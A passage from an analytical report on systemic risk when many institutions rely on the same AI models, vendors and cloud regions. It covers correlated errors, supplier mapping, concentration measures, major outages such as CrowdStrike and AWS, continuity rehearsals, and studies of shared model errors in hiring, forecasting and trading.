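Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and they wrote that the result might not extend to others. They thought separate versions could still be useful, though less reliable than the usual theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about it.

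Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

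Ron and colleagues still consider separate versions worthwhile, because a majority vote among three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. A majority vote also can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study and gives a better idea of the typical gain. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Several of the models were small or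 old, and the stronger ones shared fewer errors with other models. Using separate systems therefore helps, but a deployer that multiplies their error rates together will overestimate the benefit.

### Four questions for any risk

Whether local assessments are enough for a particular risk depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the harm grow in proportion to the number of failures?
2. Are the failures independent?
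3. Can the deployer see and control the cause?
4. Does one person deal with several of the deployers?

If harm grows in proportion to the number of deployers that fail, the expected harm is the sum of the local figures, even when the failures are closely linked. If it grows faster, as it does when hospitals are each other's backup, someone has to estimate how many could fail at once and how much the services around them could absorb. Harm can also grow more slowly. One advantage of sharing a product is that one team may be able to correct a fault for everybody in a day, while a hundred unrelated faults would each need a separate repair. Adding up the local repair costs would then overstate the total.

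Risks are much easier to add up when failures are independent, because the chance of a very bad year can then also be calculated from the local figures. A typing slip at a hospital in Leeds, for example, has nothing to do with one in Exeter. But using different vendors does not guarantee independence, as Eckhardt and Lee's result shows.

Where failures are related, an assessor needs to estimate r, but estimates are very unreliable when joint failures are rare. The faulty update in the hospital example happens on average once in 500 years. There is a 98% chance that ten years of perfect records from all 100 hospitals would include no faulty update, and the hospitals would then look independent. If one occurred in that time, the assessor would estimate the risk at 10% a year, which is fifty times too high. Adding more hospitals would not help, because their records would cover the same ten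 years.

Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes describe the same problem with bonds. They think defaults are too rare for analysts to estimate a separate correlation for each pair, so analysts can hope for at most one reliable overall figure. Correlations also rise in times of financial stress, so a figure from quiet years may be too low when accuracy matters most.

Even the correct r doesn't determine how likely it is that many hospitals fail together. In the example with the faulty update, r is about 0.2. Suppose that instead of the update there were an occasional bad year, about one in 21, in which each hospital had a 21% chance of failing, and that none failed in other years. The expected number of failures, the correlation and the variance would be practically the same as before. But the chance of ten or more failures would be nearly 5% instead of 0.2%, while the chance that all 100 fail would be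 negligible. The example supports Eckhardt and Lee, who called it "questionable" that a single correlation coefficient could capture this sort of dependence.

An assessor may still be able to tell which of two arrangements is riskier. For portfolios of interchangeable loans, Cousin and Laurent (2008) showed how to rank total losses by comparing the spread of the loans' shared default probability. It also helps to calculate the results for several plausible shared causes rather than rely on one value of r.

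Errors on individual cases are easier to study than outages, because an assessor can give the same thousands of cases to several systems and count the errors they share. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

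Whether a deployer can see and control the cause of a problem helps to decide who should act. If doctors at a hundred practices are skimming their scribe's notes, each practice has to deal with its own doctors, so the problem belongs in the deployment-level assessment even though it is widespread. If a deployer can't see the cause or can't control it, as with a faulty update or a regional shortage of temporary typists, someone who can see the whole group has to act.

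The last question matters because the same number of errors can be much worse if they all fall on the same people. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of the sound applicants who want an account, and every applicant tries all three. If the errors are independent, one sound applicant in a thousand is refused by all three. If the banks use the same model on the same data, they might all refuse the same people, and then one in ten can't get an account anywhere, which is systemic rejection. Each bank's error rate and the total number of wrong refusals are the same in both cases. But a single refusal only takes some of an applicant's time, while three leave them without an account. An assessor has to match applications across the banks to find these people, because each bank's records include only its own refusals.

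## Mapping shared suppliers and rehearsing their loss

An assessor needs to know which institutions share suppliers to estimate how many could stop on the same day. No single hospital or vendor can see this, so someone has to ask every institution the same questions and compare the answers.

### Building the map

Mapping works best when each institution starts by listing its functions, such as sending discharge letters or sorting repair requests, and records which product each one uses. A list of AI purchases would miss too much. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the full report for the European Systemic Risk Board, point out that employees sometimes use AI without knowing it because it is built into software they already have.

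The next step is to trace the supplier's own suppliers. The institution asks its vendor which base model the product uses, which cloud company runs it, and in which region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). It should also ask who can send automatic updates to the machines. The tracing could continue indefinitely, since the cloud company also has suppliers, such as its electricity provider, so it makes sense to trace furthest for the functions that can't stop for long.

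The institution therefore also records how long each function can run without the service before people come to serious harm, a limit British financial regulators call an "impact tolerance". It records what staff would use instead, and must trace that fallback's suppliers in the same way.

Finally, the assessor collects all the answers and sorts them by component instead of by institution. In the imaginary case below, three institutions have each bought an AI product from a different vendor.

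| Deployer and function | Vendor | Base model | Cloud region | Can manage without it for | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: discharge letters | A | Model X | Region 1 | 2 days | Staff from a local temp agency |
| Housing association: sorting repair requests | B | Model X | Region 1 | 4 hours | Staff from the same agency |
| Insurer: sorting claims | C | Model X | Region 1 | 3 days | Model Y, also in Region 1 |

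The three institutions' contracts list no supplier in common. Vendor A's bankruptcy would affect only the hospital, but if the provider withdraws Model X, all three lose their product at once, and the hospital and the housing association both call the same agency. The housing association has the least time, because a report of a gas leak may be waiting among reports of dripping taps. If Region 1 fails, the insurer also loses its backup model.

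Finding out which model each vendor uses is the difficult part. A vendor may treat its choice of model as a trade secret, or may send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest that day. It can also change models overnight, so the map will go out of date unless vendors have to report changes. A finished map would also interest attackers, because it lists the components whose loss would do the most damage. These are reasons to have one trusted body hold the whole map and show each institution only its own part.

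### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If three suppliers each have a third of the market, the index is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. If one supplier has the whole market, the index is 1. The index is also the chance that two randomly chosen contracts are with the same supplier, provided there are many contracts.

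The index for the three institutions in the table is 0.33 among vendors but 1 among both base models and cloud regions. A regulator who looked only at vendors would see a fairly competitive market.

Published figures often aren't detailed enough for even this calculation. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 survey of British financial firms. If those three are equal in size and the remaining suppliers are all very small, the index is about 0.21. If one of the three has nearly all of the 79%, the index is about 0.62. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat anything above 0.18 as highly concentrated, so the market is highly concentrated either way. But the chance that two firms share a cloud supplier could be anywhere from about one in five to about three in five.

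Even an exact index would miss a lot. It counts only direct contracts, so a bank that buys software from a vendor may not appear as a customer of the vendor's cloud company. It gives a tool for booking meeting rooms the same weight as one for screening payments. It also ignores geography, so it can overstate the danger of a cloud company that has a third of the market but spreads its customers over twenty regions.

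A more useful measure would be how many functions lose both their usual service and their fallback when one component is removed from the map. Removing vendor A gives a count of zero, because the hospital can hire typists. Removing Model X also gives zero, provided the agency has enough people for two customers. Removing Region 1 gives at least one, the insurer. The assessor can then note how many hours each function has left, which market share doesn't show.

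### What finance has found so far

Finance is further along than other sectors in mapping shared suppliers. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important functions. In Britain, the best recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October.

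It received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. A count of all systems would therefore understate how much firms depend on outside suppliers for the AI that matters most to them.

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' share of highly material systems rose to 53% from 35% in 2024. Over the same period, highly material systems fell from 16% to about 7% of all AI systems, although their number rose. Together, these figures imply that the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers grew by at least half. Some of that growth may come from a change in who answered the surveys, and the regulators caution against comparing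 them directly.

The earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had already found that the third-party share of AI use cases had roughly doubled since 2022, from 17% to a third. According to *BoE/FCA*, a summary of the survey by the law firm CMS, the three largest suppliers had a 73% share for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. On those figures, firms were much more likely to share a cloud supplier than a model supplier. However, firms named only the suppliers they knew about, and a model inside a vendor's product is easy to overlook.

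Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Tracing a supplier's suppliers therefore depends largely on what vendors will disclose. The responses are also uneven, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer systems each. The survey measures how often firms name the largest suppliers, but it doesn't show which functions would stop together.

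Cecchetti and colleagues explain why the usual financial tools wouldn't fill this gap. Bank stress tests use tables of who owes money to whom to trace how one bank's losses would reach the others. In a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, the institutions at the spokes may owe each other nothing, yet all of them get into trouble when the hub does. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that a flaw in a shared model, or a corrupt data update, could make many institutions fail at once, and that those tables wouldn't show this risk.

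The report compares hidden dependence with the case of AIG, an American insurer that had taken on obligations to many financial firms before the 2008 crisis. Most of its exposures were invisible even to the firms that had contracts with it, and when AIG got into difficulty, those firms rushed to close their positions. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a bank can't stage a run on a cloud company in the same way. But a bank can discover during an emergency that everyone else has the same supplier, and the report warns that institutions may learn only in a crisis that a service has no substitute.

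This argument is about mechanisms, and the report contains little measurement. Its table of how European banks use AI comes from a spring 2023 survey of 85 banks, most of which neither used AI nor planned to soon. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the table is out of date, and they decline to estimate how intense each risk is.

The European Central Bank has become more definite about the risk from concentrated suppliers. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, written for the ECB, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) said that operational risk might increase if financial firms used AI widely and its suppliers were concentrated. In the foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes that heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" already adds to operational risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*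 (2026), also from November, warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial institutions.

The ECB's detailed treatment is Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). It found that institutions can share risks through AI even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper also extends the map beyond a bank's own suppliers. A bank that has never bought anything from an AI company may have lent to a hundred businesses that depend on one. The paper's first recommendation is for better data on AI use, which suggests that the ECB can't yet draw this map either.

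Wraight describes a report by techUK, a trade body for technology companies, which argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has capability, control and choice. That seems right about ownership, but choice doesn't always remove dependence. The insurer in the table had a choice of two models, but both were in Region 1, so it still depended on that region.

### Three failures of a shared supplier

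On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to protect computers against attack. The file made the software read memory that it should not have touched. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had gone down, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them back. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many general practices in England lost access to their patient records. (Cecchetti and colleagues use this as an example of a service with too few substitutes, but misdate it to July 2025.)

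Microsoft estimated that the failure affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. It did so much damage because many of the companies that buy this kind of protection run essential services.

An IT manager could have known that Falcon was on the organisation's machines and that it updated itself. Some managers had set it to stay a version or two behind so that other customers would find the faults first, but the setting did not cover this type of file, which went to everyone at once. A doctor's practice that lost its records had little reason to ask which security software its suppliers used.

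Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, handling about 15 billion transactions a year. Ransomware hit it on 21 February 2024, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare's systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Electronic payments resumed in mid-March, but some services took months to restore. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

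Hospitals knew whether they had a contract with Change and could have worked out how many days they would last without income, but they couldn't have seen the weak portal. A clinic also couldn't fully protect itself by using a rival, because it might still go unpaid if its patients' insurer received bills through Change. About two thirds of the hospitals in the survey called switching difficult or very difficult.

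The third failure began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. In its northern Virginia region, an automated system maintained the internet address records for a database service called DynamoDB. Two copies of that system interfered with each other and left the main record empty, so other software could not find the database. Amazon restored the record in about three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen because other AWS services, including the one that starts new servers, had relied on the database. The fault also caused trouble in Britain for customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website.

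AWS customers choose their region, so they could have known whether they depended directly on Virginia. It was harder to know that some of Amazon's worldwide functions also ran from there, although Amazon's technical documentation explained this. A bank whose vendor's vendor used the region would have needed both companies to read that documentation and pass on what it said.

AI services also stop for ordinary reasons. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' products use to access OpenAI's models produced errors for much of the day. A deployer could have asked its vendor whether the product used that interface and whether the vendor had a second model ready. But even a careful deployer couldn't have known the update would go wrong.

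### Rehearsing the loss together

A map of shared suppliers helps an organiser, such as a health authority, decide which service to take away in a rehearsal and whom to invite, but it can't predict a bad file or a stolen password.

Suppose forty hospitals use letter-writing products that all run in Region 1. At nine on a Tuesday morning, the organiser tells them that the region has stopped working and nobody knows when it will return, though the exercise has it return after three days. Everything else that the map places in Region 1 also stops working, which may include the vendor's help desk, the backup model and the chat system the hospitals' IT staff would use to coordinate.

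The simplest rehearsal is a discussion around a table, which is cheap and reveals obvious problems, such as a contact list that exists only in the cloud. But participants tend to assume that their fallback works. A better test is to have a few wards in each hospital write their letters without the product for half a day, with somebody ready to switch it back on. The organiser should start with functions where a delay does little harm, and test urgent ones only by simulation.

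The observers time how long each hospital takes to notice the failure and start its fallback, then count the letters staff complete each hour and the mistakes in them. The results may be worse than the plan assumes, because people lose skills they no longer use. A secretary who has only corrected drafts for two years may be slow at writing from scratch. Cecchetti and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people rely so completely on AI that they can no longer do the work themselves.

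Observers also need to measure the backlog, because the disruption doesn't end when the service returns. If staff manage 40% of the normal work for three days, they fall 1.8 days behind. If they can then do 10% more than normal each day, they need another 18 days to catch up.

The most important thing to measure is how much outside help the hospitals would request in total. Suppose each of the forty hospitals plans to hire twelve temporary typists. An assessor checking any one plan would ring the agencies, learn that they could supply 150 people, and approve it, so all forty plans would pass. If all forty hospitals lost the model at once, they would ask for 480 people and get 150, filling fewer than a third of the posts. Continuity plans that are each sound on their own can therefore fail together. The hospitals also have to decide who gets the typists, which none of them can settle in its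 own plan.

The same thing happens when the fallback is another AI model. Suppose the failed service normally handles 60% of all requests, and its rival handles 20% and has room for a quarter more than its usual load. The rival could then take on only 5% of all requests, or one in twelve of those displaced, even if every deployer had a contract with it and had tested it. A deployer that tests its own switch at a quiet time won't discover this shortage, because the rival will have room for its requests.

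The permanent loss of a model is worth rehearsing as well as an outage of a few days. Cecchetti and colleagues mention that a court ruling, for instance on a provider's training data, could make its service unusable. Temporary typists would be little help then, because the hospitals would need a permanent replacement. The organiser could run this version on paper by asking each vendor how many weeks it would need to move to another model and how many of its customers it could move at once.

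British financial firms and regulators already practise for shared disruptions in a sector-wide exercise called SIMEX. Such joint exercises are expensive, and their results are probably optimistic because participants who know the date will prepare for it. They also can't be used to estimate how likely the failure is.

### Whether a large cloud is safer anyway

Defenders of shared services can fairly reply that a large cloud company employs more and better engineers than any hospital. Its outages make headlines, but a hundred hospitals running their own server rooms might have many more failures between them.

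We can test this with the 100 hospitals, again using illustrative figures. Suppose that a hospital with its own servers has a 4% chance of a serious failure each year, and that the hospitals fail independently. A single cloud region has only a 1% chance, but stops all 100 hospitals when it fails. The expected number of hospital failures is then four a year with separate servers and one with the cloud. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the cloud causes a quarter as much expected harm.

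If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the cloud does more expected harm than separate servers. The expected harm each year is about 100 times that of a single failure if the hospitals share the cloud region, and about 20 times if they use separate servers. To do no more harm than the separate servers, the cloud region would need a failure probability of only about 0.2% a year. That would make it twenty times as reliable as a hospital's server room, so being four times as reliable is no longer enough.

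The required advantage is smaller for common failures. If a hospital's own servers have a 30% chance each year of some shorter outage, many hospitals will have one in the same year, and the cloud needs to be only a little over three times as reliable. This calculation treats outages in the same year as simultaneous, which makes separate servers look worse than they are. A cloud might well be that much more reliable, so the case for sharing is stronger for everyday breakdowns than for rare disasters.

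The comparison so far also makes the separate servers look safer than they are, because it assumes that they fail independently. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines that hospitals owned and kept in their own buildings. If a shared cause like this, as in the beta-factor model, has a 0.1% chance each year of stopping all 100 server rooms, their expected harm rises from about 20 to about 30, and the cloud only has to keep its own yearly chance of failure to 0.3% to match them. Cloud outages may also be shorter. AWS recovered in fifteen hours, while a hospital with a small IT team can need weeks to recover from ransomware.

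The expected harm also depends on which cloud regions the hospitals use. If they are split equally among four regions, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the expected harm falls from 100 to about 26. That is close to the figure for separate servers, with a quarter as many failures. This estimate is uncertain because regions may not fail independently. In the October 2025 outage, some functions in other regions depended on Virginia. Still, "the cloud" is too broad a category to call safe or dangerous, and a map should record the region as well as the company.

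Nobody has a good figure for the 4%. A large cloud outage is news in every country it reaches, and the company usually publishes an explanation. When a hospital's own server fails on a Sunday, perhaps only its staff and an IT contractor hear of it. Public records therefore make large clouds look less reliable than they are, compared with institutions' own servers. The questionnaire for the map could ask each institution to list its own outages over the past five years, which would take little effort and provide real numbers for the comparison.

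## Measuring whether deployers make the same errors

To find the errors that deployers share during normal operation, someone has to compare how their systems handled the same cases or people and work out how much overlap chance alone would produce.

### Error agreement and systemic rejection

Suppose two AI products answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Each product gets 20 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong answer. Their error agreement, meaning how often they give the same answer when both are wrong, is 60%. If they chose among the wrong answers at random, it would be about 33%.

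*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure because simple agreement would be misleading, since two accurate products agree on most questions just because both are right.

Error agreement leaves out how often the products fail together. In the example, both were wrong on 10 questions, but if their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 4. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore measure identical wrong answers as a share of all the questions that at least one product got wrong. Here that is 6 of 30 questions, or 20%. A hospital that wants one model to check another's work should prefer this figure, because each question that only one model gets wrong lowers it.

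The measure of systemic rejection tracks people instead of questions. As in the example of the three banks, it starts from the rate that independent decisions would produce. If everyone applies to the same four employers, and each independently rejects half of them, 6.25% of applicants (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) would be rejected by all four. An observed rate of 10% would mean that 60% more people were rejected by all four than expected.

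The expected rate is necessary because some people will fail everywhere by chance, even if employers use different methods. It should be calculated from each employer's own rejection rate rather than the average. Four employers that independently reject 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of applicants also reject half on average, but only 3.8% of people would fail at all four.

### Rejected by every employer

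The best evidence from real institutions comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

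The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count this as a rejection because each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all. The records do not show whom the employers hired.

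Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figures would be about 3% and less than 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the expected rate from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher for every number of applications. The figure for ten applications represents only about 20 people, compared with more than 3,500 for four.

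Few of these people were assessed by the same model twice, because only 42 models served more than one company and applicants rarely applied to two companies with the same one. But the different models used much of the same information. Twelve of the games were common to all positions, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result would have been used in every application they made for most of a year. An assessor who compared only the models would have missed these shared results.

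Bommasani and colleagues then looked at employers that did not all depend on one vendor. They used data from an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The rate of systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. For example, 28.9% of invented applicants with four applications heard from no employer, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening through one vendor.

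That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his co-authors designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so few were weak enough that every sensible employer would reject them. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who decided separately and well would often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no measure of applicants' quality. People who have been unsuccessful also have more reason to keep applying, which could raise the rate among frequent applicants.

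A simulation with the real models addresses some of these doubts. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its other models, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. This is evidence against the idea that the people shut out were unsuitable for any job, although a recommendation does not prove that someone would do the job well.

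The researchers also drew positions at random from those an applicant might plausibly have considered. Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models had decided independently. Since the researchers set the number of applications, the persistence of unsuccessful people can't explain this gap, though differences in ability still could.

### Models from different companies

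If models from different companies made different mistakes, deployers could reduce shared errors by buying from several companies. Kim and colleagues tested whether models' mistakes differ, using two public leaderboards that record how models answer standard questions. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. Neither leaderboard tested the institutions that use the models.

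On the smaller leaderboard, average error agreement was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models had higher error agreement even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, underlying design. Buying from a different company therefore seems to reduce shared errors less than one would hope, particularly when both companies sell very good models.

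In one pair that stood out, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Error agreement could therefore help assessors map suppliers. If two vendors refuse to name their base models but their products make nearly all the same mistakes, an assessor has good reason to suspect that the products share a base model.

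Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so errors may not explain all of the difference.

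*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports a similar pattern in simulated financial trading. Seven models each decided what to trade in 64 invented situations. Good traders should all respond to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, so the researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to this gap and measured how closely the remainder matched across models.

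The correlation was higher for pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether the two models came from the same provider made no significant difference, but there were too few same-provider pairs to rule out an effect. The seven models form 21 pairs, and the models listed in the paper come from four companies with two each, so only about three pairs can have shared a provider. Each model also belongs to six pairs. Tieman and Markou point out that overlapping pairs are not independent observations, so the result for capability is less certain than 21 data points would suggest. The leaderboards have far more models and do show a small effect of the company. Together, the studies suggest that capability matters more than which company made the model.

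### Forecasts by models and people

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Each forecast's error was the stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs.

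Such correlations are easier to interpret as an effective number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of them has an error correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. This follows from the variance formula for the 100 hospitals. With r at 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent models, so asking all three is barely better than asking one.

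The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how much the models share flaws. Two forecasters who say 50% for every question have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 50 percentage points too low when the event happens and 50 too high when it doesn't. This is true even if neither copied the other or made an obvious mistake. Any surprising outcome pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that surprise isn't the whole explanation, but those people were answering different questions from the models.

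Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared Metaculus users' combined forecast from before that month with their first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' later answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models (p = 0.36).

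This is weak evidence that the errors do not spread. If the influence was as large as Spiro's estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The second forecast often came only a few months after the launch, when few people can have relied on such tools. Metaculus users are also unusually good at forecasting, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'. A tired official with a long queue of cases may be more inclined than they are to accept a model's answer.

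The people and the models may have had the same biases from the start. Before ChatGPT was released, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of an event on largely the same topics as the models did. The comparison covered only five topics, so this could be a coincidence, but models do learn from what people write. If the pattern is real, a human reviewer is a less independent check on a model than a deployer might assume.

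### Copies of one model can disagree

Two simulations suggest that deployers with the same model don't always make the same errors, so an assessor can't just count the deployers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of two copies of one model, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 depending on the model family. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

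Copies can differ much more when there is no single right answer. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the ECB published but does not endorse, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated 30 AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If many investors withdraw early, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay get less. Everyone should leave when the fund's investments are poor and stay when they are very good. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

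The researchers compared two kinds of investor. The first was a simple program that learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. These programs coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving when the investments were below a certain quality and all staying when they were above it. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which the researchers ran separately for each investor with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. For investments of middling quality, the copies split. Some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave, apparently because tiny numerical differences between runs led to different lines of reasoning.

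The copies became more consistent when each received a different, slightly inaccurate estimate of the investments' quality. The estimates gave them a basis for guessing what the others would do, and they mostly settled on the same rule for when to leave.

When the investments could fail completely, the trial-and-error programs learned to withdraw too readily and did so together, while the language models were largely unaffected, so less coordination was not always worse. These results concern one language model in one artificial game, so they are weak evidence of how often real deployers' copies would disagree. Still, an assessor shouldn't infer the correlation between deployers' errors from the number of deployers using a model. It is better to run the same cases through each deployer's system, several times if the answers vary.

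### Hard cases and good judgement

Systems can fail on the same cases because the cases are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written software. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines whether this difficulty explains the high error agreement on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.

Jo and colleagues used a statistical method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. The method predicts how often two models should be right or wrong together if nothing else connects them, and any agreement beyond that is excess correlation. When the analysis left out question difficulty, most pairs of models on the smaller leaderboard had a clear positive correlation. Including difficulty removed much of that correlation and made it slightly negative for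 some pairs.

Low excess correlation doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, so shared errors are hardest to detect when nearly all the available models make them. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to have almost no excess correlation. The correlation emerged as the researchers added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that had looked hard.

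Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an assessor must decide in advance what counts as ordinary difficulty and justify that choice. They recommend trying several reasonable baselines and investigating any differences in the results. On the larger leaderboard, they found that models clustered by developer or model family rather than by subjects such as mathematics, and concluded that some of the correlation was real. They could not settle the question for the smaller leaderboard.

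Tieman and Markou account for hard questions differently. For each pair among their 38 models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often the pair would match by chance on each question. If a question has a tempting wrong answer that most models choose, a match on it counts for little. They then tested whether the way two models write predicts the wrong answers they share. They took the models' replies to 100 unrelated chat prompts and measured how much more a data-compression program could shrink the replies together than separately, which indicates how many patterns the replies share.

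Models with more patterns in common shared more wrong answers on all ten groups of test questions, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging about 0.2. This method could serve as a first check because nobody has to mark the replies as right or wrong, but it could not replace a count of actual errors.

Some similarities between outputs have little to do with errors. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 code submissions to 285 online contests. After ChatGPT's launch, the wording of the code became more similar, but Burtch found no such change in how contestants approached the problems. Likewise, if forty hospitals' letters start to use the same phrases, the hospitals may still be making different mistakes.

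Models may also agree because they are right. Error agreement excludes these cases by counting only wrong answers, but the assessor then has to know the right answers. In hiring there may be no agreed right answer, so the pymetrics result is harder to interpret than the leaderboard results.

Agreement between models can become dangerous later, even if they agree for good reasons. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulated markets and found that prices stayed closer to true values as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, pricing errors reached five to seven times those of the random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly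 measured how readily they follow instructions. Still, it shows that correlation measured on ordinary days might not reveal how much damage the same models could do when given bad information.

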